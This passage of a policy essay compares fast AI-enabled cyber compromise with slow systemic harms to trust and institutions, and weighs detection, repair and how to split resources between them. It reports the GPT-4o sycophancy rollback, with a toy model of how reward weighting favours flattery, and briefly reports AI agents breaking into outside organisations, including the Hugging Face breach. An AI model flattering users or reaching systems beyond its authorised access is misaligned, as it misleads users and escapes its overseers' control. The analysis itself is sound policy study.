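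For example, suppose a large bank's payment system fails for three hours in March and again in June, for the same reason. Each failure affects a different 60,000 customers. A major incident of this kind must exceed at least two of DORA's thresholds, and each failure exceeds only the one for duration, because the threshold for customers is 100,000. Together, the failures affect 120,000 customers, so the bank has to report them as one major incident.

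A similar rule for AI companies would help with harms that are individually too small to report, but it would help less with gradual erosion. The bank can count its failures and trace them to one system, whereas residents who flood an office with letters may use a dozen different assistants, all working properly.

Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring continuing harms the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses rise above a set limit. AI companies could do the same with signs of psychological harm, once they agree on definitions and start measuring continuously. Agreed definitions matter even for the figures already in use. Gomez and colleagues base their estimate of 500,000 ChatGPT users on a figure of 0.07%, which they describe as covering psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. But Mengesha and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.15%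 for signs of suicidal planning or intent alone, so the 0.07% appears to cover only psychosis and mania.

Detection also depends on the baseline. If a company raised an alarm only when harm grew by more than 10% in a year, harm that grew by 9% a year would double in about eight years without setting it off. Comparing each year with a fixed starting point would avoid this.

### More time to look, and intrusions nobody sees

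One objection to the argument is that slow harm gives people more chances to detect it. A hospital may have only hours to notice an intruder before he copies its files, while researchers who study a slow decline can repeat and improve their measurements for years.

Repeated measurements can be useful even when they are incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias cancels out when researchers compare two periods. If newspapers report 5% of cases every year, twice as many reports means twice as many cases. But if newspapers become more interested in AI and start reporting 10%, the number of reports doubles even though the number of cases hasn't changed. Someone also has to start measuring early enough. Surveys of trust go back decades, but few offices have records of how well their staff worked before they adopted AI.

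Another objection is that many direct harms go unseen. The Australian government learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal 12 weeks late. The security company Mandiant reported that in the cases it investigated, attackers had been inside for a median of 11 days before being detected in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't establish whether AI-related cyberattacks were becoming more harmful, partly because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

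These objections weaken the claim that systemic harm is harder to notice, but they do much less to weaken the claim that it is harder to explain. After finding an intruder, investigators can often trace the source through accounts and server records. A pollster who finds that trust has fallen still has to do most of the work of explaining why.

### Slower recovery as a warning

A loss of resilience may also be detectable before an institution fails. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) observed that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. Their fluctuations may grow, and each measurement may become more similar to the one before.

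When trust is almost complete in the toy model, small losses shrink at a rate of 1 − *a*, where *a* is the threshold. Raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.6 halves that rate, so recovery takes twice as long, even though trust looks just as high between disturbances.

An office could look for the same sign in its own records. Suppose it can handle 100 letters a day, and a sudden surge leaves it with a backlog of 100. If 80 new letters arrive each day, it can clear 20 letters of the backlog a day and will catch up in five days. If 95 arrive, catching up will take 20 days, even though the average letter on an ordinary day would still take less than two hours. Slow recovery is therefore a sign that the office has little spare capacity.

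Some of the best evidence for these signals comes from ecology. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) gradually added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, to a lake in Michigan and compared it with a similar lake nearby. They detected warning signals more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing. But they could measure the lake every day and knew what was disturbing it, while researchers who study trust often have only one survey a year. With 20 annual readings, the correlation between consecutive readings would have a margin of error of about 0.4, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 could easily be chance.

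Warning signals can also be false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that collapsed purely by chance and found that many showed apparent warning signals beforehand. Researchers who study only past collapses may therefore overestimate how well the signals work. An office might also recover slowly for a harmless reason, such as staff being on holiday. Some collapses come without warning, such as when a very large shock hits a healthy institution.

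Even a fairly accurate signal would produce many false alarms if few institutions were in danger. Suppose 10 of 1,000 offices are close to failing, and the signal identifies eight of them but also flags 10% of the healthy ones. That makes 107 alarms, of which 99 are false. If each alarm leads only to a phone call asking whether the office needs help, finding eight offices in trouble is worth 99 unnecessary calls. But reorganising the 99 healthy offices could do more harm than the signal prevents.

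## Why systemic harm is said to be harder to repair

An office that learns in time that it is close to failing still has to recover. The argument that systemic harm is harder to repair than direct harm has five premises:

1. Systemic harm has no single fault that someone could fix.
2. Many people and organisations share responsibility for it, and none of them gains by stopping alone.
3. People and organisations come to depend on the AI systems that contribute to the harm.
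4. People lose trust faster than they regain it.
5. Repair needs the same institutions that the harm has weakened.

Repair includes restoring what people have lost, not just stopping the cause of the harm.

### No single fault

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and its staff could see the problem by Sunday. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the sycophancy, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

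OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal (a score used in training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how answers are scored during training could lead a model to flatter its users. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval has a weight of *w* and quality a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 8 − 3*w* in total and the flattering one 5 + 4*w*. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%, so raising the weight from 40% to 45% would make training favour it. Lowering the weight again would fix the model, but users would still prefer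 flattery and the company would still want to please them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that rolling back the GPT-4o update corrected some of the model's sycophancy but left the training incentives behind it in place. OpenAI's account partly supports them. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let such problems block a launch. These tests can catch a bad update, but they don't remove the commercial reason to build an agreeable model.

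The rollback is also evidence that a harm without a single fault can sometimes be easy to stop. One company ran the model, so it could replace the update for everyone within days. The PHP flaws were specific faults with a patch, but the owners of a huge number of websites each had to install it. The number of people who have to act may therefore matter more than the number of faults. For example, no company could recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

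### Many contributors

Suppose 50 news websites each earn an extra £1 million a year by publishing cheap, careless AI-written articles. Each site's articles also make readers trust online news less, which costs the industry £2 million a year, or £40,000 per site. A site that stops alone gives up £1 million to save £40,000. If all 50 stopped, each would give up £1 million and save £2 million. They would all be better off with a rule that bound everyone, but none has a financial reason to stop alone.

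Bengio and colleagues note that companies and agencies also tend to invest too little in resilience, because its benefits are spread across society. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects that protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but to a range of causes of which AI resilience is only one.

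Direct harms can also go unrepaired because the people who could fix them have little reason to. In 2016 attackers used the Mirai malware to take over hundreds of thousands of insecure cameras and routers and knock websites offline. The devices still worked, so their owners had little reason to secure them. Governments can address both kinds of harm by setting common rules, such as security standards for cameras. Weak incentives are a good reason to expect voluntary repair to fail, but they don't make repair impossible.

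### Dependence

Suppose an office can answer 100 letters a day without AI and 200 with it. When it adopts AI, it receives 80 a day, so it could easily switch back. A few years later, residents are used to quick replies and send 150 a day. Switching the AI off would now add 50 letters a day to a backlog. The office now depends on AI because it receives more letters, even if its staff are as skilled as ever.

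People can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Some compared losing it to losing a friend. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, so users' attachment delayed the change by about six months.

Governments may find it hard to change AI suppliers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that the leading AI companies offer technical support and contractual guarantees, which adapted open-weight models usually come without. They recommend that public contracts require common technical standards, so that an office can replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding its systems. This would make the office less dependent on one supplier, but it would not reduce its dependence on AI.

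Dependence can make direct harm hard to repair too, since the owners of websites built on PHP couldn't easily stop using it. The British government could take 32 services offline as a precaution, but only because people could manage without them for a while. Still, slow harm gives dependence more time to grow, which is a reason to plan, before adopting a system, how to stop using it.

### Whether trust is harder to regain

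*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) is the usual source for the claim about trust. Slovic wrote that trust usually grows slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He and his colleagues had asked people how 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the answers and found that, on a scale from −7 to 7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07. If such ratings could be added together, three pieces of good news would roughly make up for two pieces of bad news, which is a much milder asymmetry than Slovic's wording suggests.

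Later studies found that whether bad news affects trust more than good news depends heavily on what people already think. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, surveyed people about nuclear power and the food industry. Those who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views interpreted news to fit those views, while bad news still influenced people in the middle more than good news did.

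Good news can affect trust more than bad news does. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which participants read about similar events in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, but the reverse was true for pharmaceutical companies, which participants viewed less negatively.

Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

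A respected court might therefore survive a scandal, while a newspaper that most readers already distrust gets little credit for improving. This fits the idea of a threshold below which trust does not recover on its own, although none of these studies tested for one. Most asked about imaginary news from hazardous industries and measured how much trust changed, not how long it took to recover.

Evidence about real recoveries of trust is mixed. Americans' trust in the federal government reached a three-decade high shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but soon fell again. Trust can rise quickly, but a surge caused by a national emergency doesn't mean the government has become more trustworthy. The University of Oldenburg's *How the COVID-19 pandemic has affected political trust* reports that trust in television and social media recovered after falling during the pandemic, while trust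 in established print media did not.

Eiser and White's work also suggests a way to rebuild trust. In one of their experiments, news of a good policy raised trust by an average of 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.83 for news of a single good event. They suggest that a policy is more informative because it governs many future events. On this evidence, an election office would gain more trust by permanently requiring outsiders to check every count than by announcing that one count was accurate.

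### Repair by weakened institutions

To repair a harm, a society has to work out what is causing it, choose a response, carry it out and check the results. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a cycle of this kind in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Such a cycle requires researchers, competent officials and enough public agreement to act, and an overwhelmed regulator may have no officials to spare.

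However, one institution can often repair another. In February 2020, Malawi's Constitutional Court annulled the previous year's presidential election because of widespread irregularities, including altered result sheets. The opposition candidate won the new election that June. Bernardi and colleagues list reruns like this one as a possible remedy for AI-enabled election manipulation, though they advise caution. The remedy worked in Malawi because the country still had an independent court whose ruling people would accept. If voters had trusted neither the court nor the election officials, a second vote might not have settled the dispute.

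Direct harm is usually easier to repair because victims can get outside help. A hacked clinic can hire investigators, call the police and claim on its insurance, since the attack hasn't damaged any of these. A large enough systemic harm might also damage the investigators and the insurer, which would leave the clinic much worse off. The claim that systemic harm is harder to repair therefore applies best to erosion that affects many institutions at once, and so far there is little evidence that AI has caused any.

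### Direct harms that nobody can undo

Some direct harms are permanent, as when a cyberattack on a hospital delays treatment and a patient dies. The theft of private information can be almost as permanent. In 2020 an attacker published therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and sent ransom demands to thousands of its patients. A Finnish court convicted him in 2024, but nobody can make the notes private again.

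The claim that systemic harm is always harder to repair is false. It is more plausible for typical cases, because many direct harms involve money or computers, which insurers and technicians can replace. But "harder" can mean that a repair costs more, takes longer or is less complete. For example, rebuilding trust in a newspaper may take ten years and still succeed, whereas the damage to Vastaamo's patients was done in days and will last.

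### Diffuse harms that people have reversed

Another objection is that slow harm leaves time to adapt, and people have used such time well in the past. Chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit these chemicals in 1987. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls. In 2022 a United Nations-backed assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

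Leaded petrol took much longer to eliminate. Companies began selling it in the 1920s despite warnings from public health experts, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. The benefits were large once countries acted. Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994) found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, mainly because of the removal of lead from petrol and food cans. But this did not reverse the brain damage that adults had already suffered from lead as children.

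Governments took 13 years to go from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, and almost a century to get rid of leaded petrol. Having time to adapt was not enough. The table compares the conditions that helped in these cases with those that apply to cheap AI-generated fakes.

| Helpful condition | CFCs and leaded petrol | Loss of trust through cheap fakes |
|---|---|---|
| People can measure the cause and the damage | Yes: in the air, the ozone layer and blood | Partly: surveys track trust, but not how much of a decline is due to AI |
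| Regulators have few producers to control | Mostly: chemical companies and refineries | No: anyone can use a downloaded model |
| An affordable substitute exists | Yes: other coolants and unleaded petrol | No: the same tools write honest and dishonest content |
| Governments can enforce common rules | Yes: national bans, and trade restrictions for CFCs | Partly: they can punish some fraud and impersonation |
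| The damage heals once the cause stops | The ozone layer does; people poisoned as children do not | Unknown |

Bernardi and colleagues make a similar comparison with smoking and climate change. They consider AI's role in causing harm far more indirect, diffuse and unpredictable, which makes the first condition especially hard to meet. CFCs also did not weaken the governments that negotiated the treaty.

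Sycophantic assistants are a more promising target than fakes. A few companies run the most popular assistants, researchers can measure how often a model endorses a user's mistakes, and developers can train it to do so less. The main obstacle is that a company that does this may lose users to a more flattering competitor. A rule that applied to every company would help, much as the Montreal Protocol stopped companies in member countries from gaining an advantage by continuing to sell CFCs.

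### The case for resilience

Preventing every harm in advance requires knowing which ones are coming, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think is unrealistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change how they work much more slowly than companies develop new models. They recommend making resilience the main aim of policy, so that society can cope with harms that nobody has predicted.

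Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other information). The recipient's email filter has a better chance of stopping the attack. They also oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because such policies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen the free press, give governments more technical expertise and help defenders use AI. They include forms of gradual erosion, such as declining trust and a weaker press, among the risks that deserve attention.

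The best argument for this approach is that many of its measures are useful whichever forecast is right. A hospital with offline backups can recover from an attack by an AI agent or a human hacker, or from a fire. But resilience in one place may achieve little without resilience elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues write that New York's airports resumed operations relatively quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

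The assumption that change will be gradual is weaker for rapid compromise. A criminal with a new model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using it, and attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws before a patch existed. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders have AI too. But resilience can't help someone who dies in the first attack, so it needs to be combined with prevention where the damage could be permanent.

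### Where people can intervene

Bernardi and colleagues organise these choices by dividing the path to harm into five stages. A company develops an AI capability, the capability diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. In a phishing attack, for example, the initial harm occurs when a criminal gets into a company's files. He might then sell a weapon's design to a hostile government, which would be the wider impact.

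Measures that affect development or diffusion change which AI capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the damage from those capabilities without changing either. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the impact if it succeeds. They define resilience broadly, as a society's capacity to adapt.

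They want more adaptation because controlling capabilities becomes harder as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls can also block useful work. A model that refuses to discuss viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it will also be less helpful to a medical researcher.

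The table applies the framework to the flaws in PHP and to the loss of trust caused by cheap fakes. Some of the measures come from Bernardi and colleagues, who offer them as illustrations and don't claim they work.

| Point of intervention | The flaws in PHP | Loss of trust through cheap fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train models to refuse to build attacks | Make a model's output easier to identify as AI-generated |
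| Diffusion | Give defenders new models before the public | Offer voice cloning only through a monitored service |
| Avoidance | Prosecute attackers across borders | Punish election fraud; require proof that accounts belong to real people |
| Defence | Install patches; separate important systems | Use provenance records; add corrections to false posts |
| Remedy | Restore backups; compensate victims | Investigate disputed elections openly; rerun them in extreme cases |

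The evidence is stronger for computer security. A patch stops attacks on the flaw it fixes if the owner installs it in time. Sophos, which sells security products, surveyed organisations hit by ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays) for a 2024 report. The median recovery cost was $3 million where attackers had compromised the backups and $375,000 where they hadn't. Better-run organisations may have had both safer backups and lower costs, so the backups probably don't explain the whole difference.

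Some good defences block only one route of attack. Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) found that requiring a second proof of identity reduced the risk of a break-in to Microsoft accounts by more than 99%. That would do little against an exploit for PHP that bypasses the login. AI may help defenders find such flaws before attackers do. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

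Efforts to counter false content also have some measurable effect. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write and rate. Once a note appeared, people reposted the misleading post about half as often as they would have without it. The effect over a post's whole life was much smaller, because notes often appeared after the post had spread. The fall in impersonation advertisements in Taiwan is also encouraging, though its exact cause is unclear.

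Teaching people to spot false news can also make them doubt reliable news. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave people in the United States and India tips for spotting false news. Participants became better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones, but they also believed the mainstream headlines less. A campaign like this could help fewer people fall for false stories while making it harder for a reliable newspaper to convince its readers.

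None of these studies measured whether an institution regained trust. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against AI-related harms in general. Election officials could start to fill this gap by introducing a measure, such as outside checks of every count, in some randomly chosen districts a few years before others. If trust then rose more in the early districts, that would be good evidence that the measure had helped rebuild it.

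## How to divide effort between the two pathways

Governments and companies have limited money, staff and political attention, so working on one kind of harm often leaves less for the other. Some people would put fast, severe harms first, because they may leave no second chance. Others would start with systemic harms, which are already under way and could weaken society's ability to deal with anything else. Kasirzadeh proposes handling the two together.

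### Fast, severe harms first

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, a disaster that would kill 1,000 times as many people as another poses the same risk at a thousandth of the probability. Price uses commercial flying as a guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species.

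Price accepts that this reasoning could forbid almost anything if it were applied to tiny probabilities, because someone can always imagine a big enough disaster. But he argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those probabilities are expert opinions rather than measured frequencies, though he points out that risk managers often have nothing better.

His principle supports putting severe harms first, whether they are fast or slow. A gradual collapse of civilisation would deserve as much attention as a sudden one of the same size and probability. Speed still matters, because defenders can't prepare during an attack that lasts a few hours. An office with a growing backlog can still hire staff next year, but a hospital needs its backups before an attack. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues on similar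 grounds that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

However, victims of most rapid compromises so far have had a chance to recover. Hugging Face, for example, closed the breach and rebuilt its systems. The argument therefore justifies giving priority to attacks that could kill many people or do permanent damage, but not to every break-in.

### Systemic harms first

Price criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. An article in The Wire Science suggests that people who profit from AI are leading the warnings about extinction partly because discussing a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm AI is already doing.

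These critics contrast present harms with hypothetical ones. In 2023 the present harms were mostly slow and the hypothetical ones mostly fast, but this is no longer true. AI agents have since broken into real companies, while much of the damage to institutions is still only predicted.

A better reason to start with systemic harms is that a weakened institution handles later problems worse. Money spent on a public health agency's credibility could help in a pandemic, a blackout or a cyberattack. But this justifies putting systemic harms first only if AI is weakening institutions enough to affect how they respond. So far, there is good evidence only that AI has created extra work for institutions in a few places.

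### Treating the two together

Kasirzadeh recommends a tiered system. Central bodies would oversee the most advanced AI, somewhat as international agreements limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They would monitor its development, set strict rules and coordinate emergency responses. A network of other bodies would watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors and share its findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

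For example, a national institute might test each new model's ability to break into networks and delay its release if necessary. Courts, benefits offices and election offices would record how many submissions they received and how quickly they recovered from a surge. One office that recovers slowly may just be short of staff. If all three kinds of office slow down in the same few months, an agency with access to their combined records has a reason to investigate.

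Some attacks could fall between the tiers. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so criminals could attack a clinic with a model that the central body no longer considers advanced. Ordinary cybersecurity agencies would have to cover such attacks. The network could also create a lot of paperwork. Hacker and colleagues favour closer coordination between regulators, but note critics' concern that overlapping European rules could already lead to duplicate or conflicting risk assessments.

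Kasirzadeh also wants researchers to give "equal attention" to superintelligence and to the ways social risks could combine into existential ones. Equal shares are a reasonable starting point, but the best split depends on what the next pound would achieve on each pathway. Suppose a government expects cyberattacks to cause 100 units of harm and a loss of trust to cause 40, and each £1 million spent on either problem would halve that problem's remaining harm. The table shows four ways to divide £6 million.

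| Spent on cyberattacks | Spent on loss of trust | Total harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| £6 million | Nothing | 41.6 |
| £4 million | £2 million | 16.3 |
| £3 million | £3 million | 17.5 |
| Nothing | £6 million | 100.6 |

Spending everything on the larger problem is a poor choice, because the last few million pounds achieve very little. An equal split does almost as well as the best one. The advantage of splitting the money is smaller if spending does little to protect trust. If each £1 million removed only 10% of the remaining harm from lost trust, the best split would still be £4 million on cyberattacks and £2 million on trust, but it would leave 38.7 units of harm, compared with 41.6 if all the money went on cyberattacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The evidence for computer security measures is much better than the evidence for ways to rebuild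 trust, so some of the money for systemic harm should go on finding out what works.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present problems. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

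Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ only in topic. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

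| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* (second) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* (second) | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

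The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The best evidence of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group in that experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

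This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss present harms, but it doesn't show what months of such coverage would do. It also provides little evidence about budgets or laws, because participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a minister can't spend the same £1 million on both. The participants were members of the public rather than legislators, editors or research funders.

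The experiments also compared existential risks with immediate ones, not direct harm with systemic harm. The immediate risks included misinformation and job losses, which can be slow and systemic, whereas a break-in by AI agents is immediate and direct. The results therefore can't show whether attention to cyberattacks reduces concern about institutions.

The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes more broadly that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That may be true of public concern, which can grow for several problems at once, but it is less likely to be true of a fixed budget. Bengio and Hinton's group would avoid some of the conflict by enlarging the budget. They want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and ethical use, and they write that dealing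 with present and emerging harms "is not a question of either/or".

Discussing present harms may win more support for work on both pathways than warning about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the team work for advocacy groups, so independent researchers should check this result.

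### What governments and companies responded to in 2026

On 20 July OpenAI connected the Hugging Face breach to its agents, and on 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, whose agents had also attacked outside organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The next day the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

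This order of events suggests that the breaches caused the responses. The evidence is strongest for the pauses, because each company knew what its own agents had done and could change its training immediately. But OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra and might have tightened its controls anyway.

The FTC's investigation fits the pattern less well. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it began in the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, though it may have changed its direction. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC later demanded documents about marketing and privacy policies as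 well as security incidents. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that at the beginning of October the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

The White House accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, which is some evidence that the accord is linked to the breaches. But AI executives' calls for more caution may also have contributed, as may the midterm elections, which were five weeks away. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

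CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord is still voluntary, so these commitments are not legally binding.

### Whether slow harms drew a similar response

The clearest response to a slower harm was the midterm vote against data centres. Pandey reports that some politicians linked to data centres also lost their seats, although Republicans were losing elsewhere too. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump had backed the rapid expansion of data centres, despite local concerns, at the September meeting where he released the accord. A data centre is easier to oppose than a loss of trust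 because it is in a specific place and its builders usually need permission.

Congress may act on slow harms in 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control in January. In McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders lists jobs, privacy, children's mental wellbeing and the foundations of democracy among the public's worries. Trump can veto any bill that passes.

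The White House has so far concentrated on sudden threats. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* says the White House's new Super Intelligence (SI) Force will plan responses to "SI-enabled threats". The commitments from the December meeting also concern what models do inside computer systems, not their effects on employment or public trust.

Some governments have already passed binding rules on slow harms. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops slowly, but the law followed the suicides of identifiable teenagers, and one boy's mother campaigned for it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for misleading verification marks and for obstructing researchers'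 access to data. The Commission had opened that case two years earlier, whereas OpenAI announced its training pause within a month of linking its agents to the breach.

The responses to the breaches appear to have been faster than the response to any slow harm. But comparing headlines probably understates what people have done about slow harms, because many small organisations have responded separately, and their responses, like the harms, are easy to miss. For example, curl stopped paying for bug reports, and judges have penalised lawyers who cite invented cases.

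### Measures that help with both, and measures that conflict

Some measures reduce both kinds of harm, while others reduce one and increase the other.

| Measure | Likely effect on rapid compromise | Likely effect on gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors access to models | Reveals dangerous abilities and hidden breaches | Reveals company data about users' dependence on AI |
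| Keep enough trained staff to work without AI | Lets services continue during an attack | Preserves skills and judgement |
| Take services offline as a precaution | Keeps attackers out | Makes public services less dependable if it happens often |
| Require proof of identity online | Gives attackers documents to steal | Makes it harder to impersonate thousands of citizens |
| Restrict access to advanced models | Slows attackers, but also some defenders | Concentrates power in those who have access |

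Requiring proof of identity puts people's documents at risk of theft. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer service. A system that confirms someone is a real person without storing their documents would reduce this risk.

Restricting access to models is the hardest of these choices. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI and to require access controls. They also warn that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could entrench inequality and enable mass manipulation and surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions, partly because restrictions would concentrate power.

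A temporary restriction could provide much of the security benefit. Suppose the developer of the clinics' booking program gets a new model four months before criminals have anything similar, finds a flaw on the first day and releases a patch at once. If clinics install the patch at the same rate as in the earlier example, about 6% are still open to attack when criminals get a similar model, rather than the 89% that were open after five days.

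The restriction would concentrate power less if it ended on a fixed date, and if hospitals, public agencies and volunteer software projects got early access along with large companies. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues propose something similar for regulation in general, with requirements that tighten when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. But each new model could give governments and companies a reason to extend the restriction, and those with access would have an interest in keeping it.
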